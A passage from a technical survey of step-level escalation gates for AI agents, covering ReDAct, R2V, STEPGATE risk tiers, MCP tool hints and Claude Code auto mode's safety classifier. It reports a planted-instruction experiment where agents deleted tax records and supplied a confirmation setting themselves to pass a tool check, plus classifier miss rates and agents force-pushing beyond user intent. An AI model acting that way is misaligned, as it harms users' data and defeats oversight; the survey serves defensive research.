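| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

All three scores worked better on the action than on the reasoning, but the difference was small for sequence probability, which worked about as well on the reasoning as perplexity did on the action. The sequence probability score grows with the length of the text, so it may partly reflect that the model writes more when it is stuck.

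GPT-5.2 graded steps under instructions to accept any reasonable exploration and to reject repetition, wandering and the handling of irrelevant objects. The AUROC therefore measures how well uncertainty identifies unproductive steps.

The team used the same 100 runs to set the threshold, with a target of five large-model calls per run. For comparison, they built a random gate that escalated each step with a fixed probability equal to five divided by the average number of steps per run.

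The tests covered 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each task had a limit of 50 steps. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and perplexity as the score.

| Benchmark | Large model | Small alone | Random gate | Perplexity gate | Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
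| ALFWorld | Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| MiniGrid | GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniGrid | Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

In the first row, the gate made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, about 15% of the 9,898 calls needed when GPT-5.2 worked alone. In the other rows, the share was between 11% and 18%.

Most of the improvement came from calling the large model at all. In the first row, random escalation accounts for 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained over the small model, and choosing the steps by uncertainty adds the other 3.8. With 400 tasks, the sampling error on each success rate is about two points, so those 3.8 points could be chance, as could the perplexity gate's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 alone. The consistency across rows is better evidence, since the perplexity gate beat the random one by two to four points in all four. On MiniGrid with GPT-5.2,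 it did so with 697 calls, while the random gate made 892. The comparison is less fair for Llama3.3-70B on ALFWorld, where the perplexity gate made 1,426 calls to GPT-5.2 and the random gate made only 1,099.

The perplexity gate cut the cost of ALFWorld to $16.25, from $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone. The random gate cost $14.15, although it made 40 more calls. Uncertainty tends to trigger escalation late in a run, when the large model has to process a longer history.

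### Why the threshold drifts

ReDAct sets its threshold using small-model runs, many of which went wrong and continued towards the 50-step limit, producing uncertain steps. In deployment, a good action from the large model can correct a run early, so many of those uncertain steps never happen and the same threshold triggers fewer large-model calls than planned.

On ALFWorld with GPT-5.2, the perplexity gate averaged 3.6 calls per task instead of five. The random gate averaged 3.7, and because it ignores uncertainty, its shortfall must come from shorter runs. On MiniGrid, the random gate averaged 4.5 calls and the perplexity gate 3.5. This larger gap is better evidence that the perplexity scores themselves had dropped. Scores could also rise if the large model leads the agent into situations unfamiliar to the small model.

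Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest a warm-up period with escalation switched on, during which the system adjusts the threshold until the number of calls is right. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) does something similar with ReDAct's perplexity score. It runs the agent with escalation active under each candidate setting and keeps only the settings that pass statistical tests on both task reward and escalation rate. If none passes, the agent stops escalating. This guarantees that the agent stays within the budget, but it leaves the small model without help when the system could not show that the agent performs well enough.

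### R2V: fifteen signals and a trained gate

R2V's gate is a small neural network that combines several signals. Hemadri and colleagues first trained the small model on a stronger model's demonstrations and then froze it, so that the gate would learn the errors of the model in use. At every step, the small model samples five candidate actions, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the proposal. The gate receives 15 numbers about the step.

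| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Statistics of entropy and log-probability |
| Verifier | Mean, standard deviation, spread, best and worst score of the five candidates |
| Agreement | Consistency and semantic entropy of the candidates |
| Position and length | Step number, share of the step limit used, length of the history, approximate length of the goal |

The network has only about 10,000 parameters and trains in 25 seconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the computation needed to run the gate goes into generating five candidates at every step.

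For training data, the frozen small model attempted tasks under random disturbances, including failing tools, missing output, planted instructions and misleading text. Every step of a failed run was labeled 1, and every step of a successful run was labeled 0. The network's output, r, estimates the probability that the label is 1.

The training objective includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between r and the label. Suppose 30% of the steps with a certain set of features come from failed runs. Predicting r for all of them gives an average loss of 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r², which is lowest at r = 0.3. The Brier score therefore pushes r towards the true frequency.

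Another part uses *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of cases, to penalise poor performance under the worst disturbances. In R2V's main setting, training computes a loss for each disturbance from the models' fees and the fixed penalty for missed failures, averages the worst 20% of these losses, and adds a further penalty if that average exceeds 0.10. Without this term, a gate could perform well on average and still fail whenever the tools malfunction.

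The limit matters much more than the share of worst cases it applies to. When Hemadri and colleagues lowered the limit from 0.10 to 0.02 for the worst 5% of cases, escalation rose from 28% to 57% of steps, and success rose from 97.4% to 98.1%. With the limit at 0.10, success stayed between 97.4% and 97.9% and escalation between 26% and 30% for shares from 5% to 50%.

### R2V against simpler gates

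Hemadri and colleagues tested R2V on Python problems (HumanEval+), household tasks (TextWorld) and shell tasks (TerminalBench). They compared it with an entropy threshold, hand-written verifier rules and an "oracle" told in advance which runs the small model will fail. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of steps escalated, averaged over four small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

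| Gate | HumanEval+ | TextWorld | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9% / 0% | 64.6% / 0% | 81.1% / 0% |
| Entropy | 92.9% / 0.8% | 64.6% / 0% | 87.4% / 4.1% |
| Heuristic rules | 97.4% / 26.6% | 98.4% / 99.9% | 95.0% / 66.0% |
| R2V | 94.3% / 0.6% | 98.2% / 41.7% | 93.3% / 33.9% |
| Oracle | 98.6% / 8.1% | 98.6% / 35.4% | 97.8% / 18.4% |
| Large model alone | 98.8% / 100% | 98.7% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% |

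R2V came close to the heuristic rules on TextWorld and TerminalBench with at most about half as many escalations. Its advantage over entropy is clear only on HumanEval+, where it did better with slightly fewer escalations. On TerminalBench, the entropy gate gained 6.3 points by escalating 4% of steps, and R2V gained 12.2 points by escalating 34%. With such different escalation rates, it is unclear which signal is better for choosing steps. The comparison also lacks a random gate with R2V's escalation rate, which would have helped.

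The TerminalBench test set contains only about 14 distinct tasks, and the averages combine models with very different results. With Qwen2.5-7B, R2V reached 95.7% by escalating 16% of steps. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, it had to escalate 67% of steps to get nearly the same result.

The paper also lists its evaluation as offline and taking less than a minute on an ordinary processor, so the success rates appear to come from recorded runs. In a live run, the large model's actions would change the later steps, as they did in ReDAct, so both the success and escalation rates could differ.

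### Why the entropy gate never fired on TextWorld

On TextWorld, the entropy gate escalated no steps, and success stayed at the small model's 64.6%. R2V reached 98.2%, half a percentage point below the large model alone. Hemadri and colleagues conclude that token uncertainty misses many failures caused by faulty observations. In the calendar task, a broken search might return only the supplier call. The fast model would open it with complete confidence because nothing in the result suggests another meeting.

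The threshold may explain part of the failure. A gate never fires when every score is below its threshold, so a lower threshold would have escalated some steps, perhaps the right ones. ReDAct's results make this more plausible, because R2V's TextWorld benchmark is in fact ALFWorld, where ReDAct raised success from 68.3% to 80.8% by escalating on perplexity. ReDAct sets its threshold to produce a chosen number of calls, so it is very unlikely to make none. The tests also differed in that ReDAct used a much larger general-purpose model and did not disturb the observations.

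Hemadri and colleagues also tested the trained gate with some of its features blanked out, using Qwen2.5-7B. On TextWorld, the full set of features gave 98.3% success while escalating 41.2% of steps. Log-probabilities alone gave 96.5% success but escalated 64.3% of steps, and entropy alone gave 64.6% success with 2.4% escalated. With every feature except the entropy group, the gate escalated 31.8% of steps, but success was only 62.6%. Success clearly depended on which steps the gate escalated as well as how many. The team did not retrain the gate for each test, so it was missing inputs it had been trained to use. A gate trained only on log-probabilities might do better.

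### What R2V's label measures

R2V gives every step in a run the same label, 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If an agent makes its only serious mistake at step 15 of 20 and fails, all 20 steps receive a 1, including the 14 sound steps before the mistake and the five that came too late to matter. If the agent makes the same mistake in another run but recovers, the mistake receives a 0.

A gate trained on these labels estimates the chance that the run will fail if the small model continues. That estimate is a sensible basis for handing over the rest of the task, but R2V escalates one step at a time. The gate can learn to recognise difficult tasks, or runs that are already bound to fail, without learning which action needs replacing.

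The same problem affects the oracle, which marks every step of each run that the small model fails. On TextWorld, those steps make up 35.4% of the total, which is exactly the oracle's escalation rate. A gate that replaced only the decisive mistakes might need far fewer calls, so R2V's rate of 41.7% may be less efficient than it looks beside the oracle's. The TerminalBench figures are inconsistent, because 44% of the labelled steps come from failed runs but the oracle escalates only 18.4%.

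*LEASH* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, divides a task into subgoals and labels each step by the outcome of its subgoal, so an error near the end doesn't affect the labels for earlier subgoals.

The most direct label would come from rerunning the task from the same step many times, sometimes with the small model's action and sometimes with the large model's. The difference in success rates would estimate q − b, the quantity in the escalation rule. These reruns take a lot of compute and require an environment that can be restored to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but not in a real inbox after the agent has sent the message.

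None of these labels measures how consequential a step is. If an agent notifies the wrong attendees, corrects itself and finishes the task, R2V's label marks every step as safe, including the mistaken notice. If another agent searches harmlessly until it runs out of steps, the label marks every search as risky. A gate trained on these labels would learn to prioritize escalating the harmless searches over the mistaken notice.

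### Thresholds and learned policies

ReDAct and R2V judge each step separately. R2V's features include the step number, but its training does not account for how escalating now would change later steps.

*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing* also relies on a threshold. Its system, STEER, works on written reasoning problems without tools and treats each paragraph as a step. It takes the model's highest raw score, or *logit*, at each token and averages these scores over the paragraph. Across a batch of problems, the averages tend to form two clusters, one confident and one unconfident. STEER fits a bell curve to each cluster and calculates the probability that a paragraph belongs to the confident cluster. If that probability is below the threshold, the large model writes the next paragraph.

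On three mathematics benchmarks, STEER matched the average accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with 18% less computation. On planning, logic and multi-step questions, it used 31% less computation but scored 58.0%, compared with 63.4% for the large model. The paper also reports a 20% relative gain in accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, from 8.3% to 10%, or about two more correct answers out of 120.

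*Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) trains a policy over the whole sequence of steps instead. A small network receives the model's confidence, the step number, the step length and a few similar facts, and decides whether to escalate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to the final answer and the total cost. The policy can therefore learn that an early escalation is worthwhile because it prevents later errors, or that a doubtful step rarely affects the answer.

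With two Qwen mathematics models, the policy used 10% to 24% less computation than STEER on three benchmarks, at equal or slightly higher accuracy. Its network also receives information that STEER does not use, so the sequence training may not account for the whole improvement. With GPT-4.1-mini as the large model, the results were mixed. Si and colleagues set a target that no more than 2% of problems should be ones that the large model solves and the combined system fails. On olympiad-level problems, the combined system scored 38.6% and GPT-4.1-mini alone scored 43.0%, so the system missed the target.

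*TRIM* (2026) also trains a policy to accept or rewrite each reasoning step, using a trained verifier's scores. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) applies the approach to agents that use tools. These agents' tasks are long and the reward arrives only at the end, and a router in training easily ends up always choosing the small model. To prevent this, the method uses runs by the small model alone and by the large model alone as reference points for what each choice achieves and costs.

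## Adding the cost of a mistake to the decision

ReDAct and R2V escalate the steps that look likely to fail, regardless of how severe the failure would be. *RADE* (2026) argues that a router should also consider severity. STEPGATE, the step-level gate that Younesi tested on scripted calendar, email and file tasks, does this by assigning each proposed call to one of four tiers.

| Tier | Meaning | Example calls |
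|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Search the calendar |
| R1 | Small, reversible change | Draft an email, add a private event, rename the user's own file |
| R2 | Change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Email someone outside the organisation, share a file, move a meeting and notify the attendees |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file, delete a recurring event |

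The tier depends on a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A tool that deletes emails in bulk may remove three old newsletters if given a narrow filter, or empty the inbox if given none. Quantity can also change the tier. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) classifies creating one ticket as low-risk and creating 50 in a batch as medium-risk. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm done by attacks on agents, assigns each tool a fixed reversibility. This simpler scheme works for a tool that only does one thing.

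Earlier steps can also make a call more dangerous. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read private data can leak it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, move any call that could send data out to their highest class once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have paused for approval at all 29, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have paused at 18. The 11 extra pauses all came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule required approval 1,904 times instead of 1,895.

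STEPGATE's tiers combine severity with reversibility, but the two are different. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to an outsider in the highest of their five classes because nobody can unsend an email, while STEPGATE puts it in R2, below deleting a file. A gate that ranked steps by reversibility alone would call the strong model before sending a lunch invitation, although sending it to the wrong person would be trivial. A bad change to a live service, by contrast, may take a minute to undo and still cost a day's sales.

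### How STEPGATE decides

At each step, the fast model proposes a call, and the gate computes the features that need no further text from the model. These include token probabilities, the margin between the chosen tool and the alternatives, whether the arguments have the right form, earlier errors in the run, and the tier. A small classifier converts them into an estimated failure probability. The system then proceeds as follows:

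1. If the estimate is at or below a lower threshold, the system executes the call.
2. If the estimate falls in a doubtful middle band, the fast model generates several more proposals for the same step, and the gate updates its estimate according to how well they agree.
3. If the new estimate is below an upper threshold, the fast model may check and revise its call once, and the gate scores the revision. Otherwise the step goes to the strong model.
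4. If the first estimate is above the middle band, the step goes straight to the strong model, which receives a shortened version of the context.

Only doubtful steps incur the cost of extra proposals. If neither model produces an acceptable call, the agent stops or asks the user.

The tier affects this procedure in two places, the first being the thresholds, which are stricter for R2 and R3. Suppose the lower threshold is 0.30 for a calendar search and 0.10 for moving a shared meeting (invented figures, since the paper gives none). If the estimated failure probability is 0.20 for both, the search runs at once, but the move needs another check or the strong model. Under the expected-loss rule, the thresholds would be calculated from the loss and the price of escalating, but Younesi chose the paper's thresholds on validation tasks to meet an escalation budget.

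The tier is also an input to the classifier, where it can have the opposite effect. The classifier is trained on calls marked right or wrong, with no measure of harm. If the fast model rarely makes mistakes when it sends emails, the classifier will learn to give those calls lower scores. The threshold is therefore the only part of STEPGATE that becomes stricter because a mistake would do more harm.

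### Labels from tool providers

Younesi could write rules for a known set of tools, but a deployed agent may use tools from many outside providers. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. A provider can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive under the standard.

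Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a provider can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Even an accurate label describes the tool as a whole, so it cannot distinguish a filtered deletion from an unfiltered one.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started a random sample of tool servers and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers. Only 12.9% had an applicable label for whether they were destructive (the label has no meaning on a read-only tool), and 3.1% were labeled destructive.

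Where hints exist, they often differ from a closer reading of the tool. Waghmare and Sufi compared hints with their own classifications for 481 tools and found 118 differences. Of these, 61 would change whether an agent asked for approval, with the hint lower than their classification in 20 cases and higher in 41. Their classifications are not a firm standard either, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals when one of them reviewed a sample using AI suggestions.

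A gate could treat every tool as dangerous unless its label marks it as safe. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated how this rule would affect requests for human approval, using a sample of destructive tools paired with 25 open-source applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. The rule would reduce that share to 5.4%, leaving only destructive tools that their providers had labelled safe. However, among tools that looked suspicious but turned out not to be destructive, it would raise the share of pairs with a prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%. In an escalating agent, the same rule would send calls to such harmless tools to the strong model.

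STEPGATE treats provider hints as untrusted and combines them with the deployer's own policy and list of allowed tools. Waghmare and Sufi's registry gives an unrecognised call the highest class and lowers the class only when the arguments match a form known to be safe. The form has to be specific, because a database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data but can call a function that changes it.

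### Why permission is a separate decision

STEPGATE selects which model writes a call, while a separate layer of fixed rules determines whether the agent may make it, using allowed actions, rate limits and, where necessary, a person's confirmation. Younesi warns against using the gate for access control, because a low failure score is only an estimate and the strong model also makes mistakes.

A well-formed call may also be one the user never authorised. Yao and colleagues asked agents to list some notes and delete one of them, but planted an instruction in the list to delete the tax records as well. They tested five low-cost models, the kind an agent might use for most of its steps. One never deleted the records, and the other four did so in 479 of 960 runs. In one version, the tool rejected any deletion call that lacked a confirmation setting. The planted text did not mention the setting,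 but the models added it themselves and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts, so confirmation has to come from outside the model.

Developers cannot assume that the surrounding software includes an approval step. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits and found that 32 had none in their default setup.

### The test on single calls

Younesi first tested STEPGATE on 52 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model writes the right tool call. The fast model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the strong one was a compressed 7-billion-parameter version. The table shows results with every gate set to escalate 16 of the 52 steps. Self-consistency, one of the comparison methods, escalates when repeated proposals disagree about which tool to use.

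| Method | Steps escalated | Tasks solved | Wrong calls in R2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0% | 67.3% (35) | 15.4% (8) |
| Query-level router | 30.8% | 69.2% (36) | 15.4% (8) |
| Random escalation, average of five runs | 30.8% | 74.7% | 11.2% |
| Self-consistency | 30.8% | 78.8% (41) | 9.6% (5) |
| STEPGATE | 30.8% | 82.7% (43) | 3.8% (2) |
| Strong model alone | 100% | 92.3% (48) | 3.8% (2) |

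STEPGATE solved about four more tasks than random escalation, but their confidence intervals overlap widely. Before this adjustment, all the comparison gates escalated more steps than STEPGATE. Random escalation solved 75.4% of tasks with 33.8% of steps escalated, and the query-level router solved 73.1% with 42.3%. Self-consistency solved 82.7%, the same as STEPGATE, but escalated 38.5% of steps and made four wrong calls in R2 or above.

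The fast model failed 17 tasks, eight of them through wrong calls in R2 or above. STEPGATE removed six of those eight errors but only two of the other nine, which suggests that the tiers work. To test whether the tiers caused this difference, Younesi also ran the gate without them.

### What the risk features added

In the first version of this comparison, the gate without risk features seemed better, solving 45 tasks compared with 43 for the gate with them. But it also escalated 18 steps rather than 16, so the extra calls to the strong model could account for the two extra tasks. Younesi then adjusted it to escalate 16 steps as well.

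| Gate | Steps escalated | Tasks solved | Wrong calls in R2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| With risk features | 16 | 43 | 2 |
| Without risk features | 16 | 43 | 3 |

Removing the risk features left success unchanged and added one wrong risky call in 52 steps. Younesi acknowledges that this difference is too small to show a benefit from the features. Most of the drop from eight wrong calls happened even without information about severity.

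The risk features also had little room to improve the results in this test. Without them, the gate had already cut the wrong risky calls to three, and running the strong model on every step still left two. None of the tasks involved an R3 action, so the gate had no permanent deletions to catch.

Risk features did not help the classifier predict failure either. Without them, its AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.886 and its calibration error fell from 0.212 to 0.119. With so few tasks, the extra features may have caused the classifier to overfit. The paper does not report whether the gate without risk features kept its stricter thresholds for R2, so the comparison may have tested the risk tier only as an input to the classifier. The benefit of severity information in STEPGATE is therefore unproven.

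### The test on longer tasks

Younesi compared query-level and step-level routing on 100 scripted tasks, using the same two models and a simulated calendar, inbox, file store and search tool. The tasks took 4.1 steps on average and eight at most. Younesi ran every method on the same tasks, so the results could be compared task by task. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one method completed and the other failed.

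| Method | Actions escalated | Tasks completed | STEPGATE's lead in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0% | 48% | 21 (11 to 31) | 0.0003 |
| Query-level router | 30% | 57% | 12 (2 to 22) | 0.029 |
| Random escalation | 30% | 60% | 9 (−0.6 to 18.8) | 0.108 |
| Self-consistency | 38% | 66% | 3 (−5 to 11) | 0.629 |
| STEPGATE | 30% | 69% | – | – |
| Strong model alone | 100% | 82% | – | – |

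STEPGATE clearly beat the fast model alone, by 21 points, but escalating steps at random accounts for 12 of those points. The other nine, the apparent benefit of choosing which steps to escalate, could be due to chance.

These tasks included R3 actions, because Younesi wrote them to cover every tier at least twice. However, the paper does not break down the results by tier or count the wrong risky calls. A breakdown would have shown little with as few as two tasks for some tiers, because measuring rare harms takes far larger samples.

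### Consequence in a simulation

A simulation can produce as many serious mistakes as the researcher wants. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 actions and gave each action a true failure probability and a consequence between 0 and 1. They ran the simulation 20 times with 120,000 test actions each. The gates received noisy estimates of both numbers and could check an action, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person for approval. The table compares three ways to choose which actions to examine, using the same amount of computation.

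| Actions ranked by | Tasks with no failed action | Tasks with a severe error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 48.8% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 43.5% | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Failure probability × consequence | 46.3% | 5.8% | 12.6% |

Using consequence prevented most of the severe errors but completed slightly fewer tasks without error, because the gate let more minor mistakes through. A test that reports only task success would therefore rank the more dangerous gate highest. Ranking by the product gave the lowest total harm when each error was weighted by its consequence.

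Much of the benefit came from human approval, which Zhang and colleagues assumed would remove 96% of errors. When the gates could only run an automatic check that removed 58% of errors, severe errors occurred in 19.3% of tasks with ranking by failure probability and 15.5% with ranking by consequence. This gap is much smaller than the one with human approval, and the automatic check is the closer comparison to passing a step to a stronger model. The simulation also relies on the gate having a useful estimate of consequence, which is doubtful when tool labels are unreliable.

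Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on their own method, which chooses the response to each action with the lowest combined cost and expected harm. When they halved every consequence estimate, the share of tasks with a severe error rose from 7.0% to 18.8%. That was still lower than the 25.9% from ranking by failure probability at the same cost.

### A feature, a threshold or a rule

STEPGATE uses severity as one feature among many and also to shift the threshold. A simpler option is a rule that always escalates certain classes of action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies such a rule to execution. Every irreversible call goes through a separate procedure, while reversible calls run in a buffer that the system can roll back.

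A wrong tier label affects each of the three options differently. The table assumes that an ordinary failure gate still handles every call the rule does not cover.

| Use of the tier | Label too low | Label too high |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The score changes by whatever weight the classifier learned, in either direction. | The same |
| Threshold shift | A dangerous call faces the lenient threshold. | A harmless call faces the strict threshold. |
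| Fixed rule | A dangerous call loses its guaranteed escalation. | Every such call escalates, however simple. |

Using the label as a classifier feature limits the damage from a wrong label, because the other signals still count. It may also limit the benefit of a correct one, because the classifier predicts failure rather than harm. In STEPGATE's single-call test, the classifier had no R3 examples, so it could not learn a weight for that tier.

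With a threshold shift, a wrong label matters only for scores between the two thresholds. Suppose a provider labels a permanent deletion as read-only, so the gate applies the invented threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.10. At a score of 0.20, the deletion runs when it should have gone for another check. At 0.05, it runs with either label, so even a correct label doesn't stop an unsafe deletion that the gate scores too low.

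A fixed rule escalates that deletion if the label is right. If the label is too low, the deletion goes through the ordinary gate and runs, as it would have with a threshold shift. The rule's main drawback comes from labels that are too high. At two cents per escalation, a harmless search mislabelled R3 adds $20 over a thousand calls. That matters less than one lost file, but the expense grows quickly if unlabelled tools default to R3. A fixed rule therefore suits a short list of destructive calls that the deployer has checked, with a threshold shift for the rest. The strong model may still approve the wrong deletion, so the rule also needs the separate permission check.

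## How well classifiers recognise a consequential action

When a tool has no reliable severity label, the gate has to infer from the content of a step how much a mistake would matter. It usually does this with a *classifier*, a model that reads the proposed action and some context and returns a verdict.

Consequential steps are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, five of them consequential, and a fast classifier flags 90% of those five and 5% of the rest. On average, it escalates 4.5 consequential steps and about 50 others, so about one escalation in 12 is correct.

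Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm. At two cents each, the 54 escalations cost $1.09, or 24 cents for each consequential step found. If each flag interrupted a person instead, that person would face 50 needless interruptions per 1,000 steps and would soon learn to click through them.

A slower second pass can re-examine the flagged steps. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and recognises 95% of the consequential steps it receives, about seven flags remain, nearly two thirds of them correct. But overall detection falls to 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and even a perfect second pass could not raise it above 90%, because it re-examines only the steps the quick pass flagged.

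Multiplying the two rates gives the overall detection rate if the slow pass catches 95% of the consequential steps that the quick pass flags. If it instead catches 95% of all consequential steps, overall detection can be anywhere from 85% to 90%, depending on how many of them both passes miss.

The quick pass must flag more steps to raise the limit on overall detection. If it flagged 99% of the consequential steps and 15% of the others, detection after both passes would rise to 94%, but the slow pass would have to examine 154 steps instead of 54.

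### Claude Code's two-pass classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this two-pass design in *auto mode*, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch to 24 March 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. Read-only tools run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to the classifier.

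The quick pass outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. The two passes differ only in their final instruction, so the reasoning pass can reuse almost all of the cached computation.

Only the check is escalated, and the agent's own model still writes every command. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

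Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

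The reasoning pass clears about 95% of the quick pass's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the quick pass flagged. Most of the misses therefore come from the reasoning pass. A gate that only selects steps to escalate to a stronger model could use the quick pass alone, if the deployer could accept escalating 8.5% of harmless actions.

With 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

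In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The classifier detects the force-push but wrongly treats the request as permission for it. Under Anthropic's current documentation, a user has consented to such an action only if they describe it directly and specifically. An escalation gate could avoid some of these misses by assessing only whether the action is consequential and leaving consent to a separate check.

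### What the classifier reads

Both passes read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes tool results, because they can mislead the classifier as well as the agent.

Adding the explanations and results back made the classifier perform worse on the 52 real cases. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

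Removing tool results also hides useful facts from the classifier. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by supplying some of the missing facts separately, such as whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never seen. On that unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

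Some commands never reach the classifier. For example, if a user has already allowed a particular test command, that rule applies first and can let through a destructive argument. An optional setting suspends these rules for shell commands, but each check adds a delay.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

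A human reviewer would have added little to the classifier, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were with somebody else's. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many users barely read them. The study reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier.

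Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

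### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has used escalation by stakes in conversation, where the consequential step is a reply to a person and may not involve a tool. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained it on signals such as users switching models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness. These signals mostly concern how well each model answers, which is closer to the probability of failure than to its consequences.

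In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would also route conversations by sensitivity, sending those with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected (quoted in Reece, 2025).

By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system with what sounded like a broader trigger. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It chose separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT told users about a switch only if they asked.

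A message from someone in distress can be short and easy to answer fluently, so a router that measures only difficulty might leave it with the fast model, even though a bad answer could do serious harm. A broad trigger for escalation should catch more of these messages, but it will also switch models for users who are merely sad or writing fiction.

OpenAI's statements include no rates for missed or unnecessary switches and no evidence that the replies improved. It is also unclear whether the safety router still operates.

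### Dangers that the text does not show

A classifier that reads only a command may lack the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The command's effect depends on a project file that the command does not mention.

Researchers built 102 coding tasks in which a harmless-looking request runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran Anthropic's auto mode on these tasks with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and the classifier blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins.

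The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to approve it. It records the changed files, attempted network connections and output, then uses a model to check whether these effects fit the user's request. If they do not, Caper restores the earlier state. The table compares versions of this approver that received different evidence.

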